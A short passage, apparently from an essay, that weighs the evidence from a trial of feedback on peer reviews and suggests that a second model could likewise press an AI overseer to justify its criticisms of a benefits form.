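The random selection makes the effect on discussions fairly convincing. The comparison of old and new reviews is weaker evidence because it covers only people who chose to revise, and because a longer review can seem more informative without being more correct. The trial did not test whether the criticisms became more accurate, and a criticism can be specific without citing a source.

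Still, the feedback called for more detail without deleting anything reviewers had written. A team could treat an AI overseer the same way. If the overseer objected that a benefits form was confusing, a second model could ask which words would confuse whom, and how the overseer knew. The overseer might then point to the question about a fixed address and admit that it had no evidence of anyone giving up on the form there, so the team would know to test whether applicants do.
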